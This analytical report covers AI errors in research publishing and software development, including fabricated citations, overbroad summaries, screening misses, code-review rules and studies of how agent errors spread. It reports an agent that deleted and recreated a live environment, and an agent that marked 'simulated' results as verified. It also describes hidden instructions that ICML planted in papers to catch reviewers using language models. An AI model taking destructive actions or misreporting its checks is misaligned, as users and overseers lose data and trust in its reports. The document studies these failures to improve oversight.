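Researchers have measured fabricated references more thoroughly than any other AI error in papers, partly because anyone can look a reference up. The largest biomedical audit, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and published in The Lancet in May 2026, covered about 2.5 million papers. The University of Eastern Finland, whose researchers took part, reports that the team checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. The share of papers affected rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

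The audit didn't establish that AI caused the increase. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* notes that the researchers also considered, as explanations, more activity by paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake research, and changes in which journals the database includes. But the timing is consistent with AI use, since papers take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication and the steep rise began in 2024, after chatbots had become widely available.

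Another audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), produced a far higher number. It examined 111 million references in four collections of papers and preprints (papers posted before peer review) and estimated that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025 alone. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), which compares the two audits, describes this one as mainly a contrast between the periods before and after language models arrived. Such an estimate can include cases that nobody has confirmed individually, so the totals aren't directly comparable. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* also followed preprints into journals and found that 85.3% of their hallucinated references remained in the published version.

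Expert reviewers also miss fabricated citations. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that the detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025 and found 100 fabricated citations in 53 of them, about 1% of the papers. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 affected papers at three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one. At a computing education conference, verified cases rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026, according to *Testing Our Foundations* (2026). GPTZero also scanned 300 of the roughly 20,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and confirmed 50 cases, but that rate holds for all submissions only if the 300 were typical.

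Detectors also make mistakes. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects its first version, which had reported that 17% of the references in 50 surveys of AI research were phantoms. Reading the references from the papers' source files lowered the rate to about 0.14%. At that rate, even a checker that catches every fabrication and wrongly flags only 1% of genuine references would raise about seven false alarms for each real case. An editor should treat a flag as a reason to look the reference up, not as a finding against the author.

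The problem may also be declining. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) ran a late-November headline suggesting that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". Papers published in early 2026 reflect the tools of 2025 because publication takes time.

### One kind of error, three exempt tasks

Fabricated references sometimes come from literature search, as one would expect, but they can also enter at other stages. In May 2026 the Journal of Medical Ethics retracted a paper by an American high school student who had used AI to find and understand sources and hadn't checked them. False references entered Jeff Hancock's court declaration during drafting, and two other cases in science began with tasks that sound purely clerical.

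In July 2026 the journal PNAS retracted a commentary on the aging brain. The Chinese news article *谁的锅？* by 李 and 梅 (2026) reports that the commentary's two authors had given Microsoft Copilot a list of PubMed IDs, which identify papers in a medical database, and asked it to turn them into formatted references. Most of the dozen or so references it returned matched nothing in public databases. Reference software has reliably done this for decades by looking up each number, whereas a language model can produce a plausible reference without looking anything up.

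The other case happened to Topaz himself. He told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary of his own and had checked the citations because he knew that models invent them. He still missed a false one that the chatbot had added, and a journal editor caught it. That near miss gave him the idea for the audit.

ICLR doesn't require authors to disclose using AI to find literature, format references or edit for readability. Requiring more disclosures would help only a little, since the PNAS authors could have truthfully declared that they used AI for formatting and still submitted the same references. Looking up every reference would have caught the error in all these cases, whichever task introduced it. Several rule-makers already base penalties on the reference itself. NeurIPS treats a hallucinated citation as a breach of its code of conduct, and Polar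 Research's *LLMs (such as ChatGPT) and other artificial intelligence tools* warns of rejection without reconsideration unless the authors can show that the reference is real.

Checking that a reference exists doesn't show that it supports the sentence it follows. The research ethicist Mohammad Hosseini called the Lancet audit "low-hanging fruit" in comments reposted in infoDOCKET's *One in 277 PubMed-Indexed Papers In 2026 Shows Fabricated References, Says Analysis* (2026). He considers real citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete the bigger problem. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* found some evidence of bias. It compared papers containing hallucinated references with closely matched papers, and found that the genuine references in the first group favored more productive and influential authors.

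### Summaries that claim more than the paper

Suppose a trial reports that a breathing exercise lowered blood pressure in 200 office workers over eight weeks. A summary that says "breathing exercises lower blood pressure" has a real source and no invented facts, but it drops the population, the period and the past tense, so a reader could take the result as a general truth.

Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee measured this in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025). They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a summary as too broad if it removed limits on who the result applied to, changed a past-tense finding to the present tense, or turned a description into a recommendation the original didn't make. Three of the models, DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of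 cases. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies increased overgeneralization.

Those models are now old, and some of Anthropic's did well in the same test, so the percentages don't show how well today's tools perform. The kind of error matters more than the percentages. If a researcher summarizes 40 papers with such a tool and drafts the introduction herself, she could truthfully declare that no AI wrote any of her text, but the introduction would still overstate what the field knows.

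### When editing changes the claim

Rules exempt language editing more often than any other use of AI, with good reason. Such editing helps researchers who write in a second language, as ICMJE's *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* recognizes, and researchers have never had to declare their use of spell-checkers. The exemption assumes that the editing doesn't change the meaning.

An AI language edit can change a paper's claim by changing a single verb. Suppose an author writes "the exercise was associated with lower blood pressure" because her study can't show cause and effect. The tool changes this to "the exercise lowered blood pressure", which is shorter and reads better. Elsevier requires disclosure when AI makes substantive changes to sentence structure or the organization of the text, and this change is arguably neither. Polar Research exempts edits that make text more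 concise, but an editor trying to shorten a text would cut words such as "may", "in this sample" and "was associated with". An author writing in a second language may be the least likely to notice that these words are missing.

Some publishers have responded by requiring a declaration of AI use. John Benjamins' *AI policy* covers editing and rewriting because AI may introduce errors or change the meaning, and Enago's *Cambridge University Press AI Guidelines* quotes a rule that exempts basic grammar software but not more advanced tools that improve language. Such a declaration gives readers very little to act on, because "We used ChatGPT to improve the language" would appear on thousands of papers, most of them unharmed, and wouldn't show which words had changed.

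The author can check AI edits much more easily than the reader can, because she has both versions. She can compare them using her word processor's change tracking and look only at numbers, causal verbs and words that limit a claim. In a 5,000-word paper, that might take half an hour. It is therefore defensible to exempt authors from declaring AI editing, but not from checking it. ICLR requires reviewers to keep the text as it was before AI edited it. If authors did the same, they and editors could use the earlier text to settle a later dispute.

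### Evidence for each step of a systematic review

A systematic review gathers every study that meets stated criteria on a question, and often pools the results. Reviewers search databases, screen titles and abstracts, read the remaining papers in full, extract the data and combine them. AI can help with each step. Doctors and officials use these reviews to write treatment guidelines, so an error in a review can end up in the guidelines.

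The main guidance is Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE). A reader's comment under The Scholarly Kitchen's *Classifying AI Use in Manuscript Preparation* (2025) describes it as three documents, the first of which gives recommendations for each role, from review authors to tool developers. In November 2025 Cochrane, the best-known producer of medical reviews, backed RAISE in a joint position statement with the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Review authors may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigor of the review. They remain responsible for the result and must report any AI that makes or suggests judgments.

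Unlike most journal rules, this requires more than a declaration. Authors need evidence that the tool works for the particular step and kind of review they are doing. Good results in screening drug trials are little evidence that a tool can extract data from them, or screen studies of school meals.

The evidence varies by step. Christian Cao and colleagues, in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025), compared an AI system, otto-SR, with the usual method of two people working independently. In screening, the AI found 96.7% of the eligible studies and the people found 81.7%. Both correctly rejected about 98% of the others. In data extraction, the AI was right 93.1% of the time and the people 79.7%. When the team used the system to redo 12 Cochrane reviews, results became statistically significant in two and lost significance in one.

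In a randomized trial by Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues (2020), people screening abstracts on their own missed 13% of relevant studies, while pairs missed 3%. Gartlehner's team later tested data extraction inside real reviews, with a person checking what the AI had extracted. This method got 91% of items right, compared with 89% for people working without AI, and saved a median of 41 minutes per study. These results support checking both human and AI work, but not a rule that treats screening or extraction as more dangerous when AI does it.

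### The trial that went missing

In this invented review, researchers ask whether a breathing exercise lowers systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading. Five trials qualify. The standard error measures how imprecise a trial's result is. Each trial's weight in the pooled result is 1 divided by the square of its standard error.

| Trial | People | Change in blood pressure (mmHg) | Standard error | Weight |
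|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | −4 | 2 | 0.25 |
| B | 200 | −2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| C | 200 | −3 | 2 | 0.25 |
| D | 200 | −3 | 2 | 0.25 |
| E | 800 | +0.5 | 1 | 1.00 |

The AI tool reads 2,000 abstracts and excludes 1,940, including the one for Trial E. That trial mainly studied sleep, so its abstract doesn't mention blood pressure, which appears only in a table inside the paper.

To pool the results, the researchers multiply each change by its weight, add up the products and divide by the total weight. Without Trial E, the exercise lowers blood pressure by 3.0 mmHg, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 5.0, and the researchers conclude that it works. With Trial E, the reduction is 1.25 mmHg, and the interval runs from a reduction of 2.6 to an increase of 0.1, so they should conclude that the exercise has a small effect or none. A method that allows for real differences between the trials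 gives a reduction of 1.8 mmHg, and its interval also includes zero.

A reader of the finished review has almost no chance of noticing that Trial E is missing. The review gives the number of abstracts excluded, but under the usual reporting standard it explains individual exclusions only for papers that somebody read in full. Checking everything in the review against its sources would reveal no errors, because the data for Trials A to D are accurate. Leaving out Trial E also makes the review look more reliable, because I², a common measure of disagreement between trials, drops from about 40% to zero.

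If researchers declared that AI screened the abstracts, readers would know that such an error was possible, but not whether it had happened or which way it had biased the result. Someone who reread a random tenth of the excluded abstracts would have only a 10% chance of seeing Trial E's, and might exclude it for the same reason. A better check would be to search trial registers, which list what each trial planned to measure, or to have the tool keep any trial of the exercise whose abstract doesn't mention blood pressure.

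If a tool finds 96.7% of eligible trials and its misses are independent, it has about a 15% chance of missing at least one of five eligible trials. For the human pairs in Cao's comparison, the chance would be 64%. Exclusions are therefore worth reviewing whether a person or a tool makes them, because errors at this step can do great harm without being noticed.

### How often authors declare AI use

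Few authors disclose using AI. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) reports that authors did so in 3.3% of more than 105,000 manuscripts submitted to the JAMA Network's journals and 5.7% of those submitted to BMJ's, and that actual use is probably higher. At the JAMA Network, 68% of the disclosures were about using AI for language.

Researchers appear to use AI much more often than they disclose it. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues (2025) tracked the frequency of words typical of chatbots in 15 million biomedical abstracts and estimated that authors had used language models on at least 13.5% of those published in 2024. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu (2025) searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found a disclosure of AI use in 76. They also found that AI writing had grown about as fast in journals with an AI policy as in those without one. Some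 authors may have relied on an exemption for editing, and others may not know which uses they must disclose. Some may fear that editors will think less of the paper, even though hiding AI use can amount to misconduct under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*.

Clear wording doesn't guarantee honesty either. ICML banned language models only for reviewers who had chosen that rule or said they would accept it. The organizers then hid instructions in each paper that made a language model include two unusual phrases in its review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, reports that 506 reviewers broke the ban in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, and that the conference rejected 497 papers connected with those reviewers. The method mainly caught people who had pasted the whole paper into a model and copied its answer, so the real number was probably higher.

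A journal that checks papers only when authors declare AI use will therefore miss most papers whose authors used it. The Science family of journals instead runs an automated check on references that doesn't depend on whether authors disclose AI use.

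## Deciding when AI-assisted software changes need a second reviewer

Software teams depend less on declarations than journals do, because most already have a second person check each change before it takes effect. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 75% of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub required such a check for every contribution. Rule-makers in software therefore have to decide whether AI use should add anything to this review, such as another reviewer or a more senior one.

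### The path of a change

Suppose the government raises the savings limit for the home-help allowance, and the benefits office asks its software team to update the online application form (requirement). A developer works out which parts of the system use the limit (design), edits them (code) and writes tests, which are short programs that run the code on sample cases and check the results against the expected ones. A colleague reads the set of edits, called a pull request or a patch, and approves it or asks for corrections (review). The team then puts the new version into use (release).

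AI can do any step of a software change, and an error in an early step can carry through all the later ones, so that they agree with each other. For example, a request may say that people qualify if their savings are below the limit. If an AI assistant summarizes this as "at or below the limit" and writes both the code and the tests from its summary, the tests will pass. A reviewer would see that the code and tests match, and would have to open the original request to find the error. Kamalı and colleagues describe a lack of context as reviewers' main challenge, and it was already a challenge before AI.

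Most rules on AI-assisted code apply to the middle of this path. They make a person responsible for code that AI wrote, or they require a second person to approve it. They rarely cover a developer's use of AI to interpret the request, choose a design or find out how an existing system works.

### Three open-source projects

Anyone can offer changes to an open-source project, so the maintainers who decide which changes to accept often review work by strangers. NetBSD, a free operating system, has banned AI-generated code, according to Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026). In its guidelines, the project presumes that such code is "tainted" because its copyright status is doubtful, and allows exceptions only with written approval from its core team. Reviewing the code for bugs wouldn't address the copyright concern.

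LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, lets contributors choose their own AI tools. They may not use AI to fix problems labeled "good first issue", which are meant to help newcomers learn, and AI agents may not act in the project's online spaces without human approval. Contributors must read and review everything a language model produced before asking anyone else to review it, and they must be able to answer questions about it. They must also name the tool they used, according to It's FOSS's *Open Source Project LLVM Says Yes to AI-Generated Code*. According to LLVM's note on adopting the policy, the project received more AI-assisted "nuisance contributions" during 2025. The policy is partly meant to protect reviewers' time, since a stranger can now generate a patch faster than a maintainer can read it.

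The project that maintains the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, introduced a label for AI-assisted patches and dropped it six months later. *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026) reports that the rule came with Linux 7.0 in April 2026. A human had to sign off on each patch, and AI-assisted patches were supposed to carry an "Assisted-by" label naming the model. In July, the kernel developer Christian Brauner (2026) proposed shortening the label to "LLM", for large language model, because naming the models gave their makers free advertising and gave maintainers little information.

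The next day, another developer, Jeff Layton, proposed removing the label. In a message quoted in Pinchart (2026), he argued that not everyone used it and that nobody had made clear why the project wanted the information. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, wanted the label as a signal that someone had used a language model, so that he could review the patch with that in mind.

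Some developers preferred labels based on the stage of work. One list quoted by Brauner had separate labels for translating the note that explains a change, generating test cases and cleaning up logic, and ended with "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Konstantin Ryabitsev, quoted by Chehab (2026), had an AI agent mark a change "design, codegen, tests". Another participant asked how much help should count, and contrasted a patch that AI wrote from a single prompt with one that AI wrote and the developer then carefully reviewed. A stage-based label would be the same for both patches, because AI wrote the code in both, so the maintainer couldn't tell from the label whether the developer understood the code.

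The maintainers dropped the label at a meeting in Prague on 8 October. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, compared an AI ban to getting rid of text editors and said he expects contributors to "understand what they are doing". Maintainers still want to know how a patch came about, but according to a report of the meeting quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a hostile blog post, they now want that information in the cover letter, a message that accompanies a set of patches, instead of the changelog. A reviewer can still see it in time, but an engineer who investigates a fault two years later may not find it, which is one of the blogger's objections. The chief constable in the West Midlands case lacked a similar record when members of Parliament questioned him.

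The current version of *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. It also sets a rule for an earlier stage, when an AI assistant finds a significant bug. The assistant must try to build a small program that triggers the bug, and must stop if the bug turns out not to be real. Maintainers had been wasting time on unverified reports. Few of the rules for courts, medicine or science require this kind of source check on AI research.

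Neither Linux nor LLVM adds a second human reviewer because AI was involved. Linux has added AI reviewers instead. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that developers run several leading models on each patch to weed out invented findings. Ordinary human review still matters. In October, Torvalds posted ten patches for a long-standing performance problem. Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the code, the tests and the first documentation, and reviewed the code under his direction. According to Slashdot, other reviewers then found a race condition, a bug that appears only when two operations happen in an unlucky order. A rule requiring extra approval only for junior developers would have exempted these patches.

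### Amazon's outages in March 2026

Amazon's retail website failed several times in early March 2026. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes an outage on 2 March that showed customers wrong delivery times and reportedly led to 120,000 lost orders. Another outage, on 5 March, reportedly led to 6.3 million lost orders. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that this outage kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours.

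Amazon's retail technology staff discussed the outages at their weekly meeting on 10 March. According to the Financial Times's *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, wrote in a briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers needed more senior engineers to sign off any AI-assisted changes. The newspaper also saw two versions of a document prepared for the meeting. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but that reference was deleted before the meeting. According to Fortune (2026), the broadcaster CNBC had also seen internal documents with the same reference.

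Amazon denied most of this. It called the reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools false, and said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon said the cause was unrelated to AI, because an engineering team had made a user error and the company's systems had let the error have a broader impact than it should have. Amazon also told Rogelberg (2026), for *‘Proceed with caution’*, that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior approval for AI-assisted changes.

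The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A manager could have announced a rule that the company never adopted. "AI-assisted changes" is also a broader category than "AI-written code", since it includes changes that an engineer types by hand after asking an AI tool for advice. But Amazon has an interest in its version because it sells AI coding tools to other companies, and the press accounts rely on internal documents that the public can't examine in full.

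If Amazon's account is right, a rule triggered by AI-written code would not have applied to the one incident that involved AI. The error arose during research, when the tool used an outdated page, much as the benefits officer's assistant found last year's savings limit. The engineer then acted on the tool's bad advice. The broader rule that the Financial Times reported might have covered the change, but only if the engineer was junior enough and counted advice as AI assistance.

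A second reviewer might not have caught the error. A senior engineer might have known that the wiki page was out of date, but one who didn't could have checked the same page and been reassured. Correcting the page would have helped everyone who used it, with or without AI, and Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance. Amazon's explanation also points to a remedy that doesn't depend on review, which is to release a change to a small share of customers first so that a mistake affects fewer orders before someone notices.

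According to internal documents described by Canadian Occupational Safety, Amazon did tighten its rules in another way, with a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers' orders and payments. Critical changes to them would need additional approvals, fuller documentation and automated reliability checks. These duties depend on which system a change affects, so they apply equally to code an engineer wrote without AI.

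### When an agent has permission to act

An earlier dispute concerned Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business, where engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a system in mid-December 2025. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter said the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without human intervention, and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

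Amazon blamed the interruption on user error, a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that determines what a person or program may do). It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The incident affected only a service that shows customers their cloud spending, in one of the company's 39 regions. The newspaper reported a second outage linked to AI, but Amazon said it hadn't involved AWS.

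Both sides could be right about December. The agent may have chosen a destructive step, and its permissions may have been too broad. A reviewer who checked the agent's code for bugs might have found none, because the danger lay in running a valid command on a live system. Someone needed to check the agent's permissions before it started or approve the deletion before it happened. Amazon's new safeguards include mandatory peer review for access to production, the systems customers use, whether the access is for a person or an agent.

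### What happened when output doubled

The best evidence on whether a company could review every AI-assisted change comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double completed pull requests per engineer within a year. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He, Agarwal and colleagues attribute an increase of roughly 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase affected all developers at once, so they can't tell how much of it AI caused.

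Reviewers couldn't keep up. Total changes grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times.

| Share of all changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as written by AI | Near zero | About 90% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | About 19% | About 84% |

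About half of all changes received only a silent approval from a human reviewer, both before and after the increase. Under a rule requiring approval, these changes would count as reviewed, although nothing shows whether the reviewer read the code.

At one company, requiring a second human reviewer for all AI-written code would have added about 90 reviews per 100 changes, when 32 of those 100 were already getting no human review. When AI writes nearly all the code, a rule triggered by AI authorship no longer helps a team decide which changes should get its reviewers' time.

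The company is an unusually favorable case for AI use because it did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects. Elsewhere, AI's share is lower, or at least harder to detect. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that develop AI and found traceable AI use in 17% of recent changes, which is a minimum because much AI use leaves no trace. People reviewed about 80% of the changes without traceable AI use, and the review rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. But the gap disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor, so it probably reflects who submits AI-assisted changes more than the use of AI itself.

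### What reverts measure

At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) made up a slightly smaller share of all changes after the increase in output. That is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. After an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to fix a bug in the same project than to add a new feature.

The total number of faults can rise even if the share of changes that are reverted stays the same. If 2% of changes are bad enough that someone undoes them, a company that makes 1,000 changes a month will revert 20, and one that makes 3,100 will revert 62. Customers may then experience about three times as many failures, even though AI hasn't made the average change worse. He et al. found that reverts per developer increased, though more slowly than changes overall.

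Reverts also capture only some faults. A team reverts a change when someone notices a problem soon enough that undoing the change is easier than repairing it. If a developer fixes the bug with a new edit, or later work makes the original change hard to remove, the fault doesn't appear in the revert count. He et al. warn that counting reverts and follow-up fixes misses defects, incidents and code that will be difficult to maintain. In the allowance form, "at or below the limit" might never lead to a revert, because the few people with savings exactly at the limit would have no reason to complain about being accepted.

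AI-labeled changes were about six percentage points less likely to be reverts. The label on a revert shows who wrote the correction, so this figure doesn't measure how often AI-written code had to be reverted.

### Security flaws that tests miss

Security flaws are especially unlikely to lead to a quick revert, because the software can work normally until someone attacks it. In *BaxBench* (2025), Vero and colleagues had language models build the server side of web applications in 392 tasks, then ran ordinary tests on each program and attacked it. On average, they could exploit about half of the programs that had passed the tests.

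*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao et al., 2025) tested coding agents on 200 tasks from real open-source projects. The best-performing agent, which used Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code in 61% of tasks, but the code was also secure in only 10.5% of tasks. The tasks were deliberately difficult, since human programmers had introduced a security flaw in every one. The study therefore doesn't show that AI writes less secure code than people do, and newer models may do better. But the gap between the two percentages shows that passing tests can be poor evidence of security.

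Research on maintainability is mixed. Among the studies He and colleagues review, some found that AI tools made code more complex or that developers rewrote agent-written code more often. But a controlled experiment found that other developers had no more difficulty later building on code written with AI help. AI reviewers may not make up for the loss of human review. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers with AI assistance found more minor problems but no more of the serious ones.

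### AI authorship or what the change can break

Suppose the team behind the allowance system has to choose between two rules for when a change needs a second reviewer. One rule applies when AI wrote the code, and the other applies when a mistake could affect payments, eligibility or stored records. Five invented changes show how the rules differ.

| Change | Worst likely result | Second reviewer if AI wrote the code | Second reviewer if the change could do serious harm |
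|---|---|---|---|
| AI rewrites 300 lines of a help page | Confusing instructions | Yes | No |
| A developer types in a savings limit that AI found on an outdated page | Wrongful refusals | No | Yes |
| AI writes tests for the payment calculation | A payment error goes unnoticed | Yes | Only if the rule covers tests |
| An agent deletes a database it considers unused | Lost records | Unclear, since it wrote a command and no lasting code | Yes |
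| AI rewrites the payment calculation to run faster | Wrong payments | Yes | Yes |

The authorship rule requires a second reviewer for the help page but not for the savings limit, which resembles the Amazon incident. It also depends on developers to report AI use, and experience with the kernel suggests many won't do so consistently. The team can usually tell which system a change affects without asking how the developer wrote it.

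The harm-based rule has its own weakness, because someone has to decide in advance which systems matter. A date-formatting tool may look harmless until a developer uses it to calculate when payments are due. Amazon's list of 335 systems would need regular updating for the same reason. Classification is also harder because an attacker may get into an important system through an unimportant one.

Kroah-Hartman's argument for knowing about AI use remains sound. A reviewer normally assumes that the author understands the code and can explain a strange line, but when AI wrote the code, perhaps nobody understands it. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that about two-thirds of changes made by people working with AI came from contributors who didn't own the code they were changing. Among AI-assisted changes, projects approved those from developers with little ownership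 faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. The pattern was reversed for changes made without AI.

The team could therefore use potential harm to decide whether a change needs a second reviewer, and AI use to decide what that reviewer should ask. For the savings limit, the reviewer would ask where the number came from and open the official source. For the payment calculation, the reviewer would ask the developer to explain the code and would write a few test cases from the original requirement, without looking at the AI's tests. For the database, the review would have to happen before the agent got permission to delete anything.

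## Finding where errors enter and how far they travel

A stage-based rule is easiest to defend if AI errors mostly enter late, when AI drafts or decides, or if early errors disappear before they affect the outcome. The West Ham match that never happened shows that an early error can travel far, but not how often this happens. Researchers have started to measure this by reading the logs of AI agents. An agent's log records every step, whereas a benefits officer who reads a summary and signs a letter leaves little to examine.

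### Tracing an error to its origin

To trace an error, an investigator starts at the failure and works backward. Suppose the applicant for the home-help allowance appeals, and the office discovers that it refused her because it applied last year's savings limit. The investigator would look for four things.

| What to find | In the benefits file |
|---|---|
| Origin, where the error entered the work | The assistant's search returns last year's limit |
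| Propagation, the later steps that reused it | The assistant compares her savings with that limit, proposes refusal and quotes the limit in the letter |
| Symptom, where the failure shows | The office sends a wrongful refusal |
| Contrary evidence along the way | The same search also returned a notice of the new limit, which the assistant didn't use |

Stopping AI from proposing outcomes wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because an officer who decided alone but relied on the same search result would have made it too. An investigator who recorded only that the decision was wrong might still recommend that change.

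The investigator also has to decide how far back to trace an error. The old page was online because someone forgot to remove it, and that person may have been following a bad procedure. For a rule about AI use, the useful place to stop is where the error entered this piece of work.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure whose symptom reveals little about its cause. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. The visible failure was the waiting, but the error began when the agent renamed its account instead of looking Alex up in the directory.

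### Where 95 failed agent runs went wrong

The same team traced 95 failed runs by six systems in which several AI agents share a task. In 88 of the runs, the agents were trying to answer test questions for AI assistants. For each run, the team recorded the earliest fault that led to the failure.

In those 88 runs, the median error originated 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between origin and symptom was 67% of the run. Many runs were short, so the median gap was 5.5 steps, but the longest was 126 steps.

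The team also recorded what the agents were doing when the fault entered. The last column gives invented equivalents from the benefits office.

| Phase | Runs | Share | Equivalent in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving the task | 13 | 14% | Working on the wrong applicant's claim |
| Planning | 24 | 25% | Choosing to read only the application form |
| Carrying out a step | 34 | 36% | Stating a savings limit without looking it up |
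| Interpreting a result | 10 | 11% | Misreading the doctor's letter |
| Verifying | 9 | 9% | Confirming the limit without opening the rule |
| Recovering from a problem | 4 | 4% | Repeating a failed search with the wrong year |
| Finishing | 1 | 1% | Sending the letter before the work is complete |

These phases don't match the four stages of research, summarizing, drafting and deciding. "Carrying out a step" could mean running a search or writing a paragraph, and an agent may return to planning late in a run. The most common fault was a wrong decision made with adequate information (40 runs), followed by fabrication (25 runs). The study is therefore better evidence that errors enter early in a run than that they enter during research.

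That distinction matters for agents because they make decisions from the start. An agent that chooses at its second step to read only the application form has probably determined the claim's outcome. A rule that applies when AI "decides" would normally take effect when the agent proposes an outcome, which happens much later.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence of the error before the failure. In 88% of those 68 runs, no agent acted on it. Usually the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued anyway. One agent assigned to verify results noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

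An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded to trouble in 34, mostly by replanning or retrying, but none of these responses fully removed the error. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the underlying false belief, so the problem came back in another form.

These results count against the assumption that a later step will catch an early mistake, at least when the later step is another AI agent working from the same material. The runs included no human reviewers, so the results don't show whether people would catch such mistakes.

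### Why the origins may look too early

The definition makes origins look earlier because, when several faults contribute to a failure, it counts the first as the origin. If each run had three contributing faults at random points, the median origin would fall about 0.21 of the way through the run, close to the 0.18 the team found, even though faults were no more common at the start than at the end.

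An outside comparison suggests that the definition has some effect, but not an overwhelming one. In the 88 question-answering runs, people had already labeled the decisive mistake, the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. Wang and colleagues placed the origin at exactly that step in 40 runs, earlier in 37 and later in 11. When they placed it earlier, a plan or list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the decisive step acted on it.

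The gap between an error and its symptom also depends on how the symptom is defined. The team counted it as the step where the system issued its faulty final output, or where the run ended. An agent that waits for 81 turns therefore has a very long gap, although a person watching might have noticed the problem after five.

An AI, Anthropic's Claude, read each log in full and filled in the record, and the team hasn't measured how often human annotators would agree. Every record points to specific steps in the log, so readers can check it, but judgments such as whether a fault was a "decision" or a "fabrication" are less certain than the precise counts make them look.

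The sample also contains only failed runs. If an agent noticed contrary evidence and corrected its mistake, the run probably succeeded and was left out, so the 88% is not the rate at which agents ignore evidence in general. Finally, these were test tasks in closed environments, where almost no action affected an outside system. A benefits office has deadlines, incomplete files and applicants who call to complain, which could make errors either easier or harder to catch.

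### Coding agents that failed early

A larger study, *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), avoids some of these problems. It examined 1,794 runs in which coding agents worked by typing commands, 1,184 of which failed. An AI drafted the labels, but two people independently reviewed every failed run and decided the final labels. The team marked the error that determined the failure, which didn't have to be the first error.

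The median decisive error came at step 7, and the median failed run lasted 27 steps. By about step 12, half of the failed runs had passed the point after which the agent never recovered. The first visible sign of trouble typically appeared around step 16. The typical failure began about a quarter of the way through, even without counting the earliest fault, and stayed hidden for some time.

In one run, an agent tried to move into a project folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong folder. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the project and the system reported that there was no project there.

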